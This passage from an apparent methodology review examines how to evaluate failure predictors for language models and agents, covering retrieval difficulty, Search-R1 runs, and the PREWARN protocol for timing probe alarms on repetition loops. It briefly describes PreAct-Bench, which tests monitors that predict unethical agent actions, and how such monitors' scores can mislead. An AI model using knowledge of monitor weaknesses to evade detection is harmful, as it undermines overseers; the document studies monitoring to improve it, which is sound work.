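Fewer than 10% of the queries were hard at all three stages, and about half of the hard queries at each stage were hard only there. Replacing the retriever or the generator changed which queries were hard, but the amount of overlap stayed about the same.

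The 10% is hard to interpret on its own because at most 25% of queries could be in all three groups. If the three kinds of difficulty were unrelated, 1.6% of queries would be in all three, and 56% of each group would be in that group alone. The reported share in one group alone is half, which is close to 56%, so difficulty at one stage seems to be a poor predictor of difficulty at another.

The design of the study probably exaggerates this independence. The generators never saw the retrieved documents, so poor retrieval could not cause a poor answer. The generators were also small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each wrote only one answer per query. BERTScore is higher when an answer resembles a passage, so a short correct answer may score badly. For judging, the study counts disagreements without dividing by the number of judged documents, so a query with more judged documents has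 more chances to look hard. Such noise lowers the overlap between groups even if the same queries are truly hard at every stage.

The manuscript also reports that telling the generator why a query might be hard improved its answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the answers written with this hint in 53% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the year. The experiment had no control with an irrelevant hint, so the improvement may not have come from the hint's content.

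A perfect predictor for one stage can look mediocre when an evaluator scores it on the final grade. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, the search misses the necessary documents on 20, the model misreads good documents on another 10, and the judge wrongly fails 10 correct answers, for a total of 40 recorded failures. A predictor that flags all 20 failed searches and nothing else catches half of the recorded failures. Its AUROC is 1 for predicting failed searches but only 0.75 for predicting the final grade.

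Each stage's predictor therefore needs outcomes from its own stage. An evaluator can get them by replacing one part at a time, such as giving the model documents known to contain the answer and checking whether it still fails. The final answer still needs its own score, because the best documents don't always lead to the best answer, as happened with the rewritten queries.

### Requests that take many steps

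In a conversation or an agent's task, each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only 61% of the time. An evaluator can still measure the success rate of the opening prompt by running the whole task repeatedly. But two runs of a task may go wrong in different places, and a forecast made from the opening prompt can't use anything that happens later.

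In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues made a first attempt to predict failure from a model's intermediate steps. They studied Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two 7-billion-parameter models trained to write their own search queries while answering a question. Both models answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real searches with answers in Wikipedia, and usually searched about twice per question. They applied standard predictors of search quality to the first query the model wrote, then correlated the predictions with the quality of the final answer, measured by word overlap with a reference answer.

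The table gives Spearman correlations with answer quality. It compares the best predictor in each set-up with a simple count of search rounds.

| Model | Search method | Best predictor on first query | Number of search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | BM25 | 0.13 | −0.28 |
| Search-R1 | BM25 reranked by MonoT5 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| Search-R1 | E5 (dense retrieval) | 0.25 | −0.32 |
| R1-Searcher | BM25 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
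| R1-Searcher | BM25 reranked by MonoT5 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| R1-Searcher | E5 (dense retrieval) | 0.09 | −0.11 |

All the predictors correlate only weakly with answer quality, and the lowest correlation in the study is 0.01. Tian and colleagues call them all significant, but with 3,610 questions a correlation has to reach about 0.03 to be significant at the 5% level. In five of the six set-ups, the number of search rounds is more closely related to answer quality than any predictor is. That number isn't known until the model has finished, so it can't replace a prediction made after the first query, but it is a useful baseline for any score computed at the end.

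A step can also meet its own goal while taking the model further from the task. In one example, the user wanted the Chris Cornell song with the lyric "She's going to change the world". Search-R1 mistook the lyric for a title and dropped the singer's name from its second query. By the third search it was reading about a different song, and it answered "Eric Clapton". The third search had the highest predicted quality (0.851, compared with 0.837 and 0.787) because the predictor measured how well the documents matched the model's latest query, which no longer matched the user's question.

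Average predicted quality fell from the first round to the fifth. Easy questions end after one or two rounds, so the later averages contain mostly hard ones, as Tian and colleagues also suggest. The drop therefore doesn't show that a typical run gets worse as it goes on.

The same selection can inflate a predictor's score when an evaluator pools predictions from every step. Suppose 50 runs succeed after two steps and 50 fail after eight. The pool then contains 100 predictions from successful runs and 400 from failed ones, and a predictor that only counts the steps so far has an AUROC of 0.875. But at each of steps one and two, it gives every run the same score, so it doesn't separate the runs that will fail from those that will succeed. From step three onwards, only failing runs remain. A fairer test compares runs at the same step, reports how many are still going, and gives each task equal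 weight.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* reports that work from 2026 on warning of agent failures has begun to measure timing. PrefixGuard, by Huang and colleagues, limits false alarms on successful runs and measures how long before the end of a failed run the alarm comes. Its labels record only whether the run eventually failed, so the alarm may come long after the decisive mistake. Baidya and colleagues study dialogues as well as agents, and weigh the accuracy of an alert against how early in the run it comes. PreAct-Bench tests whether monitors can predict from an unfinished run that an agent will act unethically. It uses equal numbers of good and bad runs and sets no limit on false alarms, so its scores don't show how well a monitor would work when bad runs are rare.

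For long tasks, then, an evaluator should score a series of forecasts for each run, comparing each forecast with the final outcome and, if it can be identified, with the first step from which the agent did not recover. Runs of the same task should all go in the training data or all in the test data, for the same reason that rephrasings of a question should.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

Timing matters within a single answer too, as the late alarms on Apertus showed. AUROC for whole responses depends only on the highest score that a monitor reached while the model was writing, wherever that was. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* introduces a protocol called PREWARN that scores alarms by when they come. It needs responses in which somebody has marked the onset, the token where the failure begins. The protocol has three steps:

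1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of healthy responses, and set the monitor's threshold on validation data to meet it.
2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
3. Compare each alarm with the onset, and record whether it came before the failure or after it had begun.

The study applied this to repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the loops and where they began, and people checked its marks on the test responses that had reached the limit. Between 3% and 9% of the main test responses contained a loop.

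The next table compares three kinds of alarm. The first goes off only when a response reaches the length limit. The second goes off at random, with the same 5% false alarm rate. The third is a linear probe on the model's activations.

| Model | Alarm | AUROC | First alarm before onset | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length limit | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
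| Apertus | Random | 0.8901 | 25% | 985 after |
| Apertus | Linear probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama | Length limit | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 after |
| Llama | Random | 0.8810 | 34% | 632 after |
| Llama | Linear probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral | Length limit | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 after |
| Mistral | Random | 0.9026 | 17% | 1,254 after |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 after |

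(The last two columns cover only the loops that set off an alarm. The random alarms caught about a third of the loops, and the others caught nearly all of them.)

The length alarm again has a nearly perfect AUROC because every loop runs to the limit and very few healthy responses do, but it never warns in time. The probe warns before most loops start on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral it usually detects a loop only after it has started.

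Probes with nearly equal AUROCs can also differ in how much warning they give. On Apertus, two ordinary probes and one that also adjusts the layers below it all had AUROCs above 0.997. In the 256 tokens before the onset, the adjusted probe flagged more than three times as many tokens as either of the others. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the rankings by AUROC and by this kind of warning had a Kendall's tau of only 0.33, so a team that picked its probe by AUROC could easily choose one that gave much less warning.

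The researchers then rearranged the probes' scores within each response. One version shuffled the scores at random, and another kept only the highest. Both have the same AUROC as the original probe because the highest score in each response is unchanged. With false alarms limited to 1%, the first alarm came before the onset of about 95% of loops in the shuffled version and 1–2% in the other. Neither version could be used as a monitor, but they show that AUROC for whole responses doesn't measure timing.

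The probe also raises many false alarms. If 1,000 Apertus responses include 32 loops, as in the test, the probe warns in time on about 21. At its measured false-alarm rate of 5.6%, it also interrupts 54 healthy responses. That may be acceptable if the system only has to sample another answer, but it would waste a lot of work if a task had already been running for an hour.

The results depend on where the study places the onset of a loop. It uses the start of the first cycle, before anyone could see the repetition, and a later onset would make every alarm look earlier. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after most healthy responses have ended, so the probes may partly track length. The probes also did worse on two kinds of prompt missing from training (competitive programming and medical reasoning), where the linear probe warned before only 20% of the loops on Llama and 12% on Mistral.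 Repetition loops are also an unusually visible failure. The protocol could be applied to harmful or unsupported statements, but the study leaves that to future work.

Including predictions made after the event has begun can make a predictor look better than it is. The same paper cites an evaluation of a hospital's sepsis model by Kamran and colleagues, in which the AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before doctors had begun to test or treat the patient, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model had apparently learned in part from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

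### Where the prompt remains a workable unit

Scoring each prompt is still reasonable when the question is short, the answer can be checked, and the model is fixed. Few intermediate steps can go wrong, and an answer of a few words ends soon after the first sign of failure. The labels also stay valid until someone changes the model or its settings.

Scoring predictions on individual prompts can still be useful when a model's answers are sensitive to wording. In every combination of model and question set that Faghih and colleagues tested, at least 53% of the questions got the same label in all wordings. More importantly, a real user sends one wording and receives an answer to it. If the test prompts are a random sample of what users typed, they already include the usual variety of wording, so a score per prompt measures how well the predictor will do on similar traffic. That score can't establish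 that a question is hard however somebody asks it.
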